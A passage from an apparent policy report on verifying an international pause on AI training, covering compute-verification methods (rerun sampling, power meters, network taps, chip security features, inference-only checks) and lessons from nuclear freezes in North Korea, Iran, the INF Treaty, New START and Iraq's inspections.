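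The formula holds only if inspectors choose segments at random after the developer has committed to the record, and if every rerun gives the right answer. The last condition is unrealistic because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. A rerun of an accurate segment may therefore not match exactly, and inspectors have to allow some tolerance. If the tolerance were so generous that a rerun caught a false segment only half the time, the 95% in the first example would drop to 78%. If it were so strict that one accurate segment in a thousand failed, 300 reruns would produce at least one false alarm in 26% of audits of honest developers. Inspectors would need an agreed way to repeat a failed test before accusing anyone. Baker and colleagues also list as unsolved the problem of detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun.

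The most important assumption is that the record covers all the work the chips did. If the developer left forbidden work out of it, every recorded segment would be genuine. The share f would then be zero, and so would P, no matter how many segments were rerun. The inspectors therefore need an independent measure of the total work the chips did.

### Accounting for all the work

#### Power meters

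Every operation uses energy, which inspectors can measure at the power supply without relying on the owner's chips or software. But in tests by Kimpson and colleagues, the energy per operation varied about 25-fold on the same A100 GPU, so very different amounts of computation can produce the same reading.

They summarise the uncertainty as

β = largest amount of hidden work the reading can't rule out ÷ what the chip could do in the same period.

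The denominator uses the number format the owner declared, such as 16-bit arithmetic. β can exceed 1 because the chip may be faster in another format.

Kimpson and colleagues calculated that β could be as high as 1.16 for inspectors who had the meter and could confirm the declared format. At that value, the meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to slightly more than the chip's entire declared capacity. This is a cautious upper limit, because it combines several worst cases that may never occur together. In an actual test they hid work equivalent to a β of 0.41, so the true worst case on this chip lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

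More information would help. Each row below keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What inspectors know or assume, besides the power reading | Upper limit on β |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Any hidden work resembles one of two pieces of a language model that the authors tested | 0.071 |
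| The chip was in use throughout, so it never drew as little as a cold one | 0.059 |

Inspectors today could achieve only the first row, because nobody has a deployable way to check a chip's clock speed from outside. Without that check, rerunning the declared work barely helps, and the limit stays near 1. The last two rows depend mainly on assumptions about the cheater.

Kimpson and colleagues tested single A100s and leave the extension to many chips open, so it's hard to say what these figures mean for a whole data centre. As a rough illustration, if the same fractions applied to 10,000 H100s, the hidden work at 0.41 could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days and 10²⁷ in about eight years. At 0.059, it could reach 10²⁴ in about 20 days, but 10²⁷ would take more than fifty years.

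The real bound may well be looser than the tests suggest. Kimpson and colleagues read the energy from a counter on the chip, but an external meter would also include power lost in conversion and cooling, which adds uncertainty. They also couldn't control the clock speed, as an owner could. However, they used only total energy. The pattern of power use over time might help distinguish training from inference, and an antenna beside the rack might reveal the clock speed, but they left both for later work.

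#### Network taps

Chips working on one large job constantly exchange data. A device called a network tap can copy this data, and inspectors would check the copy against the declared job. Baker and colleagues propose that both governments vet the taps. They say some versions could be fitted to existing chips, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware around the chip.

The traffic may contain the model and customers' data, which the owner won't want to hand over. A tap can instead give inspectors only a hash of each portion, while the owner keeps the data. Inspectors later ask for a random sample, check it against the hashes, and rerun the sampled computation on a small cluster that both sides guard. The sampling formula then applies to a record the owner didn't write alone. It is harder to show from the traffic that the monitored cluster ran the claimed workload and nothing else, which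 Baker and colleagues list as an open problem.

#### Security features in chips

The third approach would use the chip's own security features to show inspectors what it is running. With secure boot, a chip starts only software that carries an approved digital signature. With confidential computing, the chip keeps data encrypted while in use and can issue a signed statement of which software it has loaded. Companies already use some of these features to protect their own data.

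Baker and colleagues think this approach could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, because no outside sensor is as close to the computation. But inspectors would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, so Beijing would have to believe statements signed by American-designed chips, and Washington those signed by Chinese chips. Baker and colleagues list checking that a finished chip matches its published design as an unsolved problem, and insecure chips might have to be replaced.

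### What is ready in late 2026

| Method | What it can show | Access it needs | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut and seals | The chips are doing nothing | Building and power supply | Usable now |
| Whole-lab inspection | What staff are working on, and what the logged jobs are for | Offices, staff, messages, code, logs | Usable now, but untried between states |
| Audited computing accounts | How the logged chip-hours are divided | Database of all jobs | On paper |
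| Rerunning saved work | Whether the recorded work really happened | Snapshots or outputs, data, code, a trusted cluster | Pilot under construction for inference, on paper for treaty checks of training |
| Network taps | Whether traffic matches the declared job | Cables between the machines | Pilot under construction on one rack |
| Power meters | A rough ceiling on total work | Power supply, and ideally sensors beside the chips | Laboratory tests on single chips |
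| Security features in chips | Which software ran | Chips that both sides trust | Basic versions on sale, treaty-grade ones on paper |

The pilot in the table belongs to Amodo, a hardware engineering firm. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* says the company is combining network taps with DiFR, a method for checking a model's outputs by recomputation, on a rack of H200s, Nvidia's successor to the H100. It also describes a project in which Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted instruments to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan for that project and publishes the results, including failures. This is the developers' own account and contains no results, but the independent attackers are a good sign, because success with cooperative owners alone would be little evidence that a method works against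 a government that wants to cheat.

In a July 2025 paper, Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, found plausible ways to address every implementation problem they identified. But they expected owners to be able to get around the taps, sensors and chip features until researchers had made substantial progress. Researchers have since kept working on most of the same problems, and more than a hundred researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss confidential computing, recomputation and analogue sensors, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

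Jeremie Harris, co-founder of Gladstone AI, which has assessed AI risks for the US government, takes a similar view. He told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the technology to confirm confidently that China had stopped does not exist today. AI Frontiers maintains that no breakthrough is needed. The two disagree mostly about whether inspectors, by reading messages and talking to staff, would notice what a hostile government had kept out of the owner's logs. If they would, existing methods are enough for a high cap, and if not, the instruments have to be finished first. Nobody has tested this, though a government could do so at home by secretly asking a company to hide a harmless project from inspectors.

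Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states may refuse agreements they can't verify, so investing in verification now can widen their political options later. The argument is convincing for verification instruments, which take time to build and test. It also implies that the order in which researchers build them can affect which agreements states will accept.

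### Inference first, or training as well?

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*, describes two goals for verification. Inference-only verification would establish that monitored chips do nothing except run permitted models. Training verification would check that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. Lui sees growing interest in starting with inference-only verification, and cites AI 2040, a plan that recommends this order.

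Inference is easier to check than training because the model stays the same. Inspectors can take a fingerprint of an approved model once, and later test a saved answer by giving the same model the same question. In training, the parameters change at every step, so each test needs the right snapshot of the model, the training data used after it and a copy of the training code. Under an inference-only rule, inspectors also wouldn't need to measure the size of a run, since any training on the monitored chips would be a violation. If a pause had begun with a shutdown, the rule would also let data centres go back to serving customers sooner.

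Lui warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into this approach, but considers it useful and isn't calling for a rush into training verification. The draft agreements give good reason for the warning, because all four numerical limits proposed so far allow some training, and even the strictest allows monitored runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. A government that could verify only inference couldn't enforce any of these limits as written. It would have to ban all training on monitored chips, including training for medical uses or to make models safer, or rely on human inspectors for the exceptions. That might be acceptable for six months but would be much harder to sustain for ten years.

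Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference less clear. In this form of post-training, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The improved model then tries again. Making the attempts is inference, and only the adjustment is training in the narrow sense.

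Inference can take up most of the chips' time in a training run. For a model with N parameters, generating one token (a word or part of a word) takes about 2N FLOP, and learning from it takes about 6N. But chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. If, for illustration, they reached 10% utilisation while generating and 40% while learning, generation would take 57% of the chip time, or 84% if the developer trained on only one attempt in four.

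An inspector who checked only whether the chips were doing inference could therefore miss a training run whose parameter updates happened in another building. Checking the model's fingerprint is a better test, because the next round of attempts needs the updated model, which isn't on the approved list. But this doesn't catch the first round, because those attempts are ordinary text from an approved model, which somebody could save and use for training elsewhere. The proposed inference-only chips described in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* have the same gap, since they could still generate the attempts.

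Reinforcement learning also complicates a cap in FLOP. If the developer trains the model on one in four of the attempts it generates, generation uses 8N FLOP for every 6N used in training, so counting generation more than doubles the run's total FLOP. An agreement would have to state whether generation counts towards the cap.

Human inspectors have an advantage here, because they can read the code that scores the attempts and ask what the results are for. AI Frontiers also proposes that they monitor how much computing a company uses for internal inference. Heavy reinforcement learning would raise that figure, but so would engineers using the company's models to write ordinary software, so inspectors would have to go back to the logs to tell the two apart.

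## How long have nuclear freezes under inspection lasted?

There has been no AI pause to learn from, so the closest record of how long inspectors keep their access comes from nuclear programmes. Since 1994, North Korea and Iran have each frozen parts of their nuclear work under inspection more than once. The shortest freeze lasted less than nine months and the longest about eight years. Inspections under two arms treaties between Washington and Moscow continued for about nine years under one and about thirteen under the other.

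These lengths run from the day inspectors first confirmed that work had stopped to the day it restarted or inspectors lost access, whichever came first. Counting from the signing would include deals that collapsed before any inspector arrived, as one did in 2012.

A state can make material for a bomb in two ways. It can run a reactor, which turns some of the uranium in its fuel into plutonium, and then reprocess the used fuel, which means dissolving it to extract the plutonium. Or it can enrich uranium, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges to concentrate the rare form that a bomb needs. Reactors and reprocessing plants are large and hard to hide, but centrifuges fit in an ordinary industrial building. In both countries the inspectors came from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations.

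### North Korea refuses a special inspection

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985, promising not to build nuclear weapons, but the inspection agreement that the treaty requires came into force only in April 1992. North Korea then declared that it had extracted plutonium once, in 1990. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), cites unverified public accounts that put the amount at about 90 grams.

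The inspectors' samples contradicted this. The plutonium and the waste that North Korea showed them didn't come from the same batch of fuel, according to the IAEA's *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée* (2011), so North Korea must have extracted more than it had admitted. The missing waste would help inspectors work out how much more. In September 1992 they had seen the visible part of a suspect building, which was under military control and appeared to have one storey. The IAEA later received information that it also had an underground level, which they hadn't visited.

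In February 1993 the IAEA's director general invoked a right to special inspections and asked to visit two undeclared sites in North Korea. Special inspections resemble the challenge inspections in the AI proposals. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military and unrelated to nuclear work. In March it announced that it would leave the NPT, but it suspended the withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect.

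For the next year North Korea let inspectors do little more than service their cameras and seals. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the director general reported in December 1993 that this limited access no longer gave meaningful assurance even about the declared sites. In May and June 1994 North Korea emptied the fuel from its one working power reactor without letting inspectors set aside rods for later measurement. Those rods were the best evidence of how much plutonium the reactor had made. According to GAO, the IAEA told its members that the damage was irreversible.

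### The Agreed Framework, 1994 to 2002

A visit by former US president Jimmy Carter calmed the crisis, and in October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would stop work at five facilities: a small reactor, a fuel plant and a reprocessing plant, all at Yongbyon, and two larger reactors under construction. In return it would get two modern power reactors, by a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. The United States and its partners set up a consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), to deliver the reactors and the oil.

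An IAEA team visited all five facilities between 23 and 28 November 1994 and confirmed that they were idle, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1995). From then on, inspectors lived at Yongbyon. According to GAO, they sealed equipment, ran cameras, and could enter some unsealed areas with 20 minutes' to an hour's notice. At the two unfinished reactors, they took photographs a few times a year and compared them with earlier ones.

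The inspectors were confident that the five facilities stayed frozen, and in 2001 US intelligence agencies agreed, according to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK (North Korea) Chronology for 2002*. But they never had all the access they wanted. GAO lists four gaps:

- North Korea wouldn't give adequate information about parts it had made for the unfinished reactors. It said it had made half of the graphite blocks for one and none for the other, although the US defence secretary had expected both to be complete by 1996.
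- It ran some of the reprocessing machinery briefly each month to keep it in working order in case the deal collapsed. Inspectors watched these sessions but couldn't be sure there were no others.
- It refused to let them put instruments on the tanks of liquid waste, which held evidence about its past plutonium production.
- It would consider visits to some technical buildings only case by case.

These disputes reflected a disagreement about where the inspectors' rights came from. The IAEA thought they came from the 1992 inspection agreement, which was still in force. North Korea maintained that, at the frozen facilities, they came only from the Agreed Framework, its deal with the United States. That deal had also postponed the question of North Korea's past plutonium until much of the first new reactor was complete. In 2000 the IAEA estimated that answering it would take three to four years,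 but North Korea refused even to discuss a plan for the work.

The reactor project ran late. Workers poured the first reactor's concrete in August 2002, and the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* gives 2008 as the earliest year it could have operated. On 16 October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had acknowledged a secret programme to enrich uranium. The IAEA wrote to North Korea on each of the next two days to ask about the programme and offer talks, but received no reply. In November KEDO decided to stop the oil shipments, starting with December's.

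The freeze then ended in under three weeks. On 12 December North Korea announced that it would restart the facilities because the oil had stopped, and asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras. The IAEA's director general proposed a meeting of experts to arrange ordinary inspections in place of the freeze. Between 21 and 24 December North Korean staff cut seals and disabled cameras at the reactor, the fuel plant and the reprocessing plant, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002). They also cut the seals on a pond that held about 8,000 used fuel rods containing a significant amount of plutonium. The last two inspectors left on 31 December, after a week without most of their instruments.

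North Korea justified expelling the inspectors with its old legal argument, writing that they had come to monitor the freeze and so their mission had ended with it. It left the NPT in January 2003, announced that it had finished reprocessing the 8,000 rods by the end of June, and said in October 2006 that it had tested a nuclear device.

North Korea's freeze lasted eight years and about three weeks, from the first verified halt to the first broken seals. It also did lasting damage to part of the programme. The fuel plant decayed while idle, and when the IAEA reviewed the programme in 2011, North Korea had still not resumed work on the two large reactors.

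### The 2007 shutdown and the Leap Day deal

North Korea agreed in February 2007 to shut Yongbyon down again, this time in talks with the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea. IAEA inspectors confirmed on 17 July that the same five facilities were idle. In some ways they had better access than before. According to the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK)* (2007), they could enter any location at the reactor and the fuel plant, and any part of the reprocessing plant where seals and cameras were impractical. But they had no right to account for nuclear material, and they never saw the plutonium North Korea had extracted since 2002.

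North Korea also began to disable equipment, and in June 2008 it demolished the reactor's cooling tower. North Korea stopped the work that summer, complaining that Washington had not removed it from the US list of state sponsors of terrorism as promised. By September it was bringing removed equipment back to the site, according to World Nuclear News' *Non-proliferation dominates as IAEA looks to the future*. It had the IAEA take the seals off the reprocessing plant and told the inspectors they could no longer enter. Washington took North Korea off the list on 11 October, and within days the inspectors were back in the plant.

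In April 2009 North Korea launched a rocket, and the UN Security Council condemned the launch. On 14 April North Korea ended all cooperation with the IAEA. The agency's inspectors removed their seals, switched off their cameras and left two days later. The Washington Times (2009) reported that four American monitors followed on the 17th. North Korea announced on 25 April that it was reprocessing fuel again, and it tested another nuclear device a month later. The shutdown had lasted 21 months, with a gap of about three weeks at one plant.

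North Korea and the United States tried again on 29 February 2012, soon after Kim Jong Un came to power. Under the Leap Day deal, North Korea promised to halt nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and nuclear work at Yongbyon, including enrichment, and to readmit inspectors. In return, the United States would send 240,000 tonnes of food. The two governments issued separate statements, and neither mentioned satellite launches. Within three weeks, North Korea announced one. It said a satellite launch wasn't a missile test, but the United States replied that both used the same technology. The rocket failed on 13 April, the United States withdrew the food aid, and North Korea said it was no longer bound by the deal. No inspector had arrived, so no part of the freeze was ever verified.

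### Iran's suspensions, 2003 to 2006

Iran's first freeze began after an exiled opposition group revealed in August 2002 that the country was building a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. In October 2003 Iran promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment and accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and information. The suspension took effect on 10 November.

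The parties soon disagreed about what the first agreement covered. Iran had stopped feeding uranium gas into centrifuges but continued to build them. In February 2004 it agreed to stop building them too, but it resumed that summer after the Europeans backed an IAEA resolution criticizing Iran. It also went ahead with conversion, the step that turns processed uranium ore into gas for the centrifuges. Under a second agreement, signed in Paris in November 2004, Iran suspended all of this work from 22 November, and inspectors put seals on the equipment.

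Iran called the suspension voluntary and temporary. The Europeans wanted a permanent end to enrichment in return for trade, technology and security guarantees, but did not make a full offer until August 2005. On 1 August, before receiving the offer, Iran announced that it would restart conversion, and it did so a week later. In January 2006 it broke the seals at Natanz, and in February it began feeding gas into centrifuges again. Conversion had stopped for eight and a half months and enrichment for 26 months. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol that February, but inspectors kept working under its basic safeguards agreement and could see the work resume.

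### The interim deal and the 2015 agreement

The next freeze came after seven more years of enrichment and increasingly severe sanctions. In November 2013 Iran and six powers, including the United States, signed an interim deal. From 20 January 2014 Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20%, by which point most of the work of reaching weapons grade is done, and began to dilute or convert its existing stock. It kept enriching to 5%. Inspectors could visit its two enrichment plants every day. The six powers eased some sanctions and released $4.2 billion of Iran's frozen oil revenue in instalments over the first six months, so each side could soon see whether the other was keeping its commitments.

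The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which replaced the interim deal on 16 January 2016, capped Iran's uranium enrichment rather than freezing it. Iran could enrich uranium to 3.67% and hold up to 300 kilograms of the enriched uranium as gas. It could run about 5,000 basic centrifuges at Natanz but could not enrich uranium at its other plant, Fordow. Inspectors also monitored the workshops that made centrifuge parts, which would have made it harder to equip a secret plant. If Iran refused a visit to an undeclared site, the dispute had to be resolved within 24 days.

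IAEA inspectors repeatedly found Iran within the main limits. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions that cut off much of Iran's oil trade. Iran stayed within the limits for another year while the European signatories looked for a way to keep trade going. It then began to exceed them in announced steps. Inspectors confirmed on 1 July 2019 that Iran had passed the 300-kilogram limit, and a week later that it was enriching above 3.67%. Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow in November. By late 2020 it held about twelve times the permitted stock.

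In December 2020, days after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist, Iran's parliament passed a law demanding further steps. Iran resumed enrichment to 20% on 4 January 2021, and on 23 February it withdrew the additional inspection rights it had granted under the JCPOA. The halt in 20% enrichment had lasted almost seven years, while the cap had lasted less than three and a half before Iran broke it. Inspectors kept their full access for nearly 20 months after the first breach, which suggests that Iran wanted the other parties to see each step and respond to it.

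### Two treaties between Washington and Moscow

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union each gave up a class of ground-launched missiles and inspected the other, and neither paid the other to do so. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. Votkinsk still made a permitted long-range missile that resembled the banned SS-20, so the Americans checked every vehicle leaving the factory that was large enough to carry an SS-20.

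Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty continued through the collapse of the Soviet Union and ended on schedule in May 2001, after thirteen years. The treaty itself had no end date, but the United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. Russia had developed the missile at a different company from the one inspectors had monitored, and the most important tests took place years after the last inspection.

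New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each and allowed each up to 18 visits a year to the other's bases. The two governments suspended visits in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and the visits never resumed. In August 2022 Russia refused to readmit inspectors, arguing that Western sanctions kept its own inspectors from travelling. In February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty over American support for Ukraine. Russia said it would still observe the limits, but outsiders could then check this only from a distance. The treaty expired in February 2026.

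| Case | What the parties stopped or capped | Inspectors' rights | Length | Who ended it, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1994–2002 | Five plutonium facilities | Resident team, seals, cameras, short-notice visits | 8 years | North Korea, after KEDO stopped the oil |
| North Korea, 2007–2009 | The same five | Resident team, seals, cameras, wide access inside the plants | 21 months | North Korea, after the UN condemned its rocket launch |
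| North Korea, 2012 | Tests, long-range launches and work at Yongbyon | Promised but never used | None verified | North Korea launched a rocket and the US withdrew its food aid |
| Iran, 2003–2006 | Enrichment | Seals, cameras, Additional Protocol | 26 months | Iran, which wanted its right to enrich accepted |
| Iran, 2004–2005 | Conversion | Seals, cameras, Additional Protocol | 8½ months | Iran, for the same reason |
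| Iran, 2014–2021 | Enrichment to 20% | Daily access to the enrichment plants | Almost 7 years | Iran, after the US reimposed sanctions |
| Iran, 2016–2019 | Level and stock of enriched uranium (cap) | As above, plus centrifuge workshops and disputed sites | Almost 3½ years | Iran, after the US reimposed sanctions |
| INF Treaty, 1988–2001 | A class of missiles | Resident team at one factory on each side, visits elsewhere | 13 years | Nobody: the inspection period ran out |
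| New START, 2011–2020 | Numbers of long-range weapons (cap) | Up to 18 visits a year | 9 years | The pandemic stopped visits, and Russia then refused to resume them |

### Why the freezes ended

Three things plausibly ended these freezes: undeclared activity outside the inspected sites, promised benefits that didn't arrive, and a change of government. No freeze ended because inspectors caught secret, forbidden work at a site they were monitoring. The seals and cameras worked well enough while they were in place.

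#### Undeclared activity elsewhere

The Agreed Framework is the best evidence for this explanation. The freeze covered the plutonium facilities at Yongbyon, but the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium, which it could do elsewhere. North Korea disputed the accusation in 2003, but later evidence supports at least part of it. The IAEA concluded that a cylinder of uranium gas shipped to Libya in 2001 had very probably been filled with North Korean uranium, which would mean that North Korea had an undeclared conversion plant. In November 2010 North Korea showed American visitors a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges, in a building at Yongbyon that inspectors had been able to visit until April 2009. It's hard to see how anyone could have built and equipped the hall in 19 months without years of earlier work at other sites.

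But secret activity doesn't always end a freeze, and the other side's response seems to matter as much as the discovery. In September 2007, two months into the second Yongbyon shutdown, Israel bombed a building in Syria. Washington later said it was a reactor built with North Korean help, and the IAEA judged in 2011 that it was very likely a reactor. The shutdown continued for another year and a half. The exposure of Natanz led to a freeze because Iran wanted to keep the matter away from the UN Security Council.

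#### Benefits that didn't arrive

This explanation fits the most cases. North Korea lifted its first freeze a month after KEDO voted to stop oil shipments, and Iran exceeded the JCPOA's limits after losing most of the trade it had been promised. The clearest evidence is from autumn 2008, when North Korea barred inspectors from one plant because the US had withheld a promised step, then let them back in within days of the US taking that step.

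A government that wants to leave a deal for other reasons has an incentive to blame a broken promise, so its stated reasons are weak evidence by themselves. Iran's complaint is more credible than North Korea's because Iran kept to the limits for a year without the benefits, while North Korea had probably been working on enrichment while the oil was still arriving. The two explanations also overlap in 2002, since KEDO stopped the oil because of the suspected enrichment. A broken promise doesn't explain April 2009 well either. Talks on verification had broken down the previous December, but North Korea expelled the inspectors after a UN rebuke, not after a missed delivery.

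#### A change of government

Donald Trump's election clearly mattered to the JCPOA, which his predecessor had negotiated and he had promised to leave, but he waited 16 months after taking office before withdrawing. The Agreed Framework lasted nearly two years under George W. Bush, whose administration decided in a 2001 review to seek better implementation of the deal. Iran announced that it would restart conversion two days before President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, who is often associated with the decision, took office.

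New leaders have also started freezes. Kim Jong Il agreed to one within months of his father's death in 1994, and Hassan Rouhani won Iran's presidency in 2013 on a promise to settle the nuclear dispute. The INF inspections continued even after the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's two signatories, dissolved. A change of government therefore seems to threaten deals that only one party in a country supports, rather than inspected freezes in general.

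### How far this applies to chips

Nine rows are too few to estimate how long an AI pause would last, and they aren't independent. Seven come from two countries, two of the Iranian rows overlap, and North Korea and Iran could each learn from the other's experience. States also choose when to accept a freeze. North Korea and Iran did so under threat of sanctions or force, often when they stood to gain from a delay. A country that feared neither sanctions nor force might never sign, or might behave quite differently after signing. The INF inspections stopped after thirteen years, when the treaty allowed them to, so they show only that inspections can last that long.

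Some features of these cases are still relevant to chips, and several are discouraging. Idling five facilities at Yongbyon stopped all known plutonium production in North Korea, because the country had no other suitable reactor. The owner of an idle data centre, however, could train the same model on chips elsewhere. A freeze on chips is therefore more like a freeze on centrifuges, which inspectors found much harder to verify.

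AI training would also be faster to restart. Ten days after inspectors left Yongbyon in 2009, North Korea announced that it had begun reprocessing, and it did not finish until the end of August. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could pass the lowest proposed cap within days. North Korea kept its reprocessing machinery ready with monthly maintenance, while a company would keep its chips ready by continuing to serve customers. A long freeze also wouldn't wear down an AI programme as it did the one at Yongbyon, because researchers could keep improving algorithms on paper and in small experiments even as the chips aged.

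The Votkinsk factory is the closest match to a data centre that is allowed to run models but not train large ones, because it kept working and inspectors had only to separate permitted products from banned ones. They could do this with a tape measure and an X-ray machine because an SS-20 has a fixed size, whereas a training run has no outward shape. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that AI abilities change every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to keep revising their procedures, while the procedures of the 1997 chemical weapons treaty are still largely valid. They also note that an AI inspectorate would compete for staff with companies that may pay several times as much as the IAEA.

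The dispute over North Korea's old fuel rods suggests that negotiators could require chip owners to preserve evidence from the first day of an agreement. The Agreed Framework let North Korea postpone questions about its past, and the evidence decayed in the meantime. For chips, the equivalent evidence is sales records, job logs and saved snapshots of models, which owners routinely delete. If they had to keep these, inspectors could still establish later what somebody had trained before the pause, even if the owners wouldn't let anyone read the files yet.

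In 2002, North Korea claimed that the inspectors' rights had ended with the freeze. Negotiators of an AI agreement could also guard against that claim by putting inspection in a separate treaty that would continue if the limits lapsed. The host could still expel the inspectors, but it couldn't use the lapse as an excuse, and a government that only wanted to renegotiate the limits could do so with the inspectors still in place.

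A pause between the United States and China would resemble the INF Treaty more than the deals that rewarded North Korea and Iran. Each country's reward would be the other's restraint, so there would be no oil shipments to suspend or sanctions to reimpose. Inspections lasted longest under the two reciprocal treaties, but this may be less because of reciprocity than because each side had to give up so little. Both sides kept thousands of nuclear warheads throughout, whereas a pause would stop work that each government considers vital to its economy and armed forces.

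Suspicion alone could undermine a reciprocal pause, as the loss of oil undermined North Korea's freeze in 2002. If Washington believed that China was training a large model at a hidden site, it would lose its reason to hold back, even if it was wrong. The Agreed Framework had no way to settle such a suspicion. It did not yet require North Korea to accept special inspections, as GAO notes, so when the country was accused of enrichment, the inspectors living at Yongbyon couldn't demand to look anywhere else.

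Challenge inspections are meant to fill this gap, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who studied 33 arms control treaties, observe that governments have tended not to request them when a great power backs the suspected violator. They suggest that unusual readings from computing monitors should automatically trigger a visit, so that no government has to make the accusation. In a pause between the United States and China, where the suspect would itself be a great power, the threshold for those readings would probably be among the hardest terms to negotiate.

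## What happens after a state shuts its inspectors out?

When a state shuts out nuclear inspectors, other governments tend to argue for months before they act, and the inspectors lose knowledge they may never get back. Between them, Iraq and Iran have tried nearly every form of exclusion. Inspectors returned to Iraq after almost four years and found none of the weapons stockpiles that many governments had come to believe existed. Inspectors in Iran have not seen the most important uranium since June 2025, and the IAEA can't say where it is now.

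### The right to refuse an inspector

States can legally exclude some inspectors. Most members of the NPT have an inspection agreement based on a model text called INFCIRC/153. Under these agreements, the IAEA needs a state's consent before it assigns an inspector there. The state may object when the IAEA proposes an inspector or at any time afterwards, and the IAEA must then propose someone else. If a state's repeated refusals impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the Board of Governors, the 35 member governments that oversee the agency. The model text does not specify how many refusals are too many or what the Board should do about them. IAEA rules from 1961, before the NPT existed, gave states a similar right, with 30 days to accept or reject a proposed inspector.

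Paragraphs 18 and 19 of the model text go further. Under paragraph 18, the Board can tell a state to take any step that is "essential and urgent" for verifying that nuclear material hasn't gone into weapons. Under paragraph 19, the Board may report a state to the UN Security Council if it finds that the IAEA can't verify this, even without proof that the state diverted anything. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it, and must consider how much assurance earlier inspections have provided. A state can take most disputes about its agreement to arbitration, but not a finding under paragraph 19.

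The table lists forms of exclusion from the mildest to the most complete.

| What the state does | Examples | What inspectors lose |
|---|---|---|
| Mistreats inspectors | Iran, 2021 | Little at first, though some may avoid the posting |
| Rejects individuals or a nationality | Iraq, 1997; Iran, 2023 | Experience, and control over who inspects |
| Keeps the recordings from cameras | Iran, from 2021 | The record, unless the state hands it over later |
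| Removes the cameras | Iran, 2022 | Any record of what happens next |
| Closes a building or a group of sites | Iraq, 1992; Iran's bombed sites, from 2025 | Everything at those sites |
| Ends cooperation or expels everyone | Iraq, 1998; North Korea, 2002 and 2009 | Nearly everything except what satellites and informants provide |

Even the mildest form of obstruction can be reported to the Board. The IAEA (2021) reported to the Board on Iran's treatment of inspectors, some of whom had complained of invasive body searches by security staff. The order in the table is only rough, because removing the cameras from one centrifuge workshop may do more damage than closing several minor laboratories to inspectors.

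### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. The IAEA inspected the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), inspected the rest. Iraq had lost the war, so it had no right to choose its inspectors or close a site to them. Trade sanctions would continue until the Council accepted that Iraq had disarmed.

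Iraq began to obstruct the inspectors within weeks. In June 1991 soldiers kept them out of a barracks near Baghdad while trucks removed large electromagnets built to enrich uranium. A few days later the inspectors found the trucks at another site and photographed them as guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in July. That September, more than forty inspectors refused to hand back documents about nuclear weapons work, and Iraqi forces held them in a Baghdad car park for four days before letting them leave with the documents.

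In July 1992 Iraq refused to let UNSCOM into the Ministry of Agriculture. Inspectors watched the building for more than two weeks but left after threats to their safety. A new team went in at the end of the month and found nothing relevant, but nobody could establish whether relevant material had been there earlier.

Iraq also secretly destroyed many of its weapons in the summer of 1991, without inspectors present, and kept few documents, so it couldn't later prove that they were gone. It concealed a biological weapons programme until July 1995. The next month Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and Iraq handed over hundreds of thousands of pages that it said he had hidden on a chicken farm. Kamel told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed all its weapons, but by then they had little reason to take an Iraqi official's word for it.

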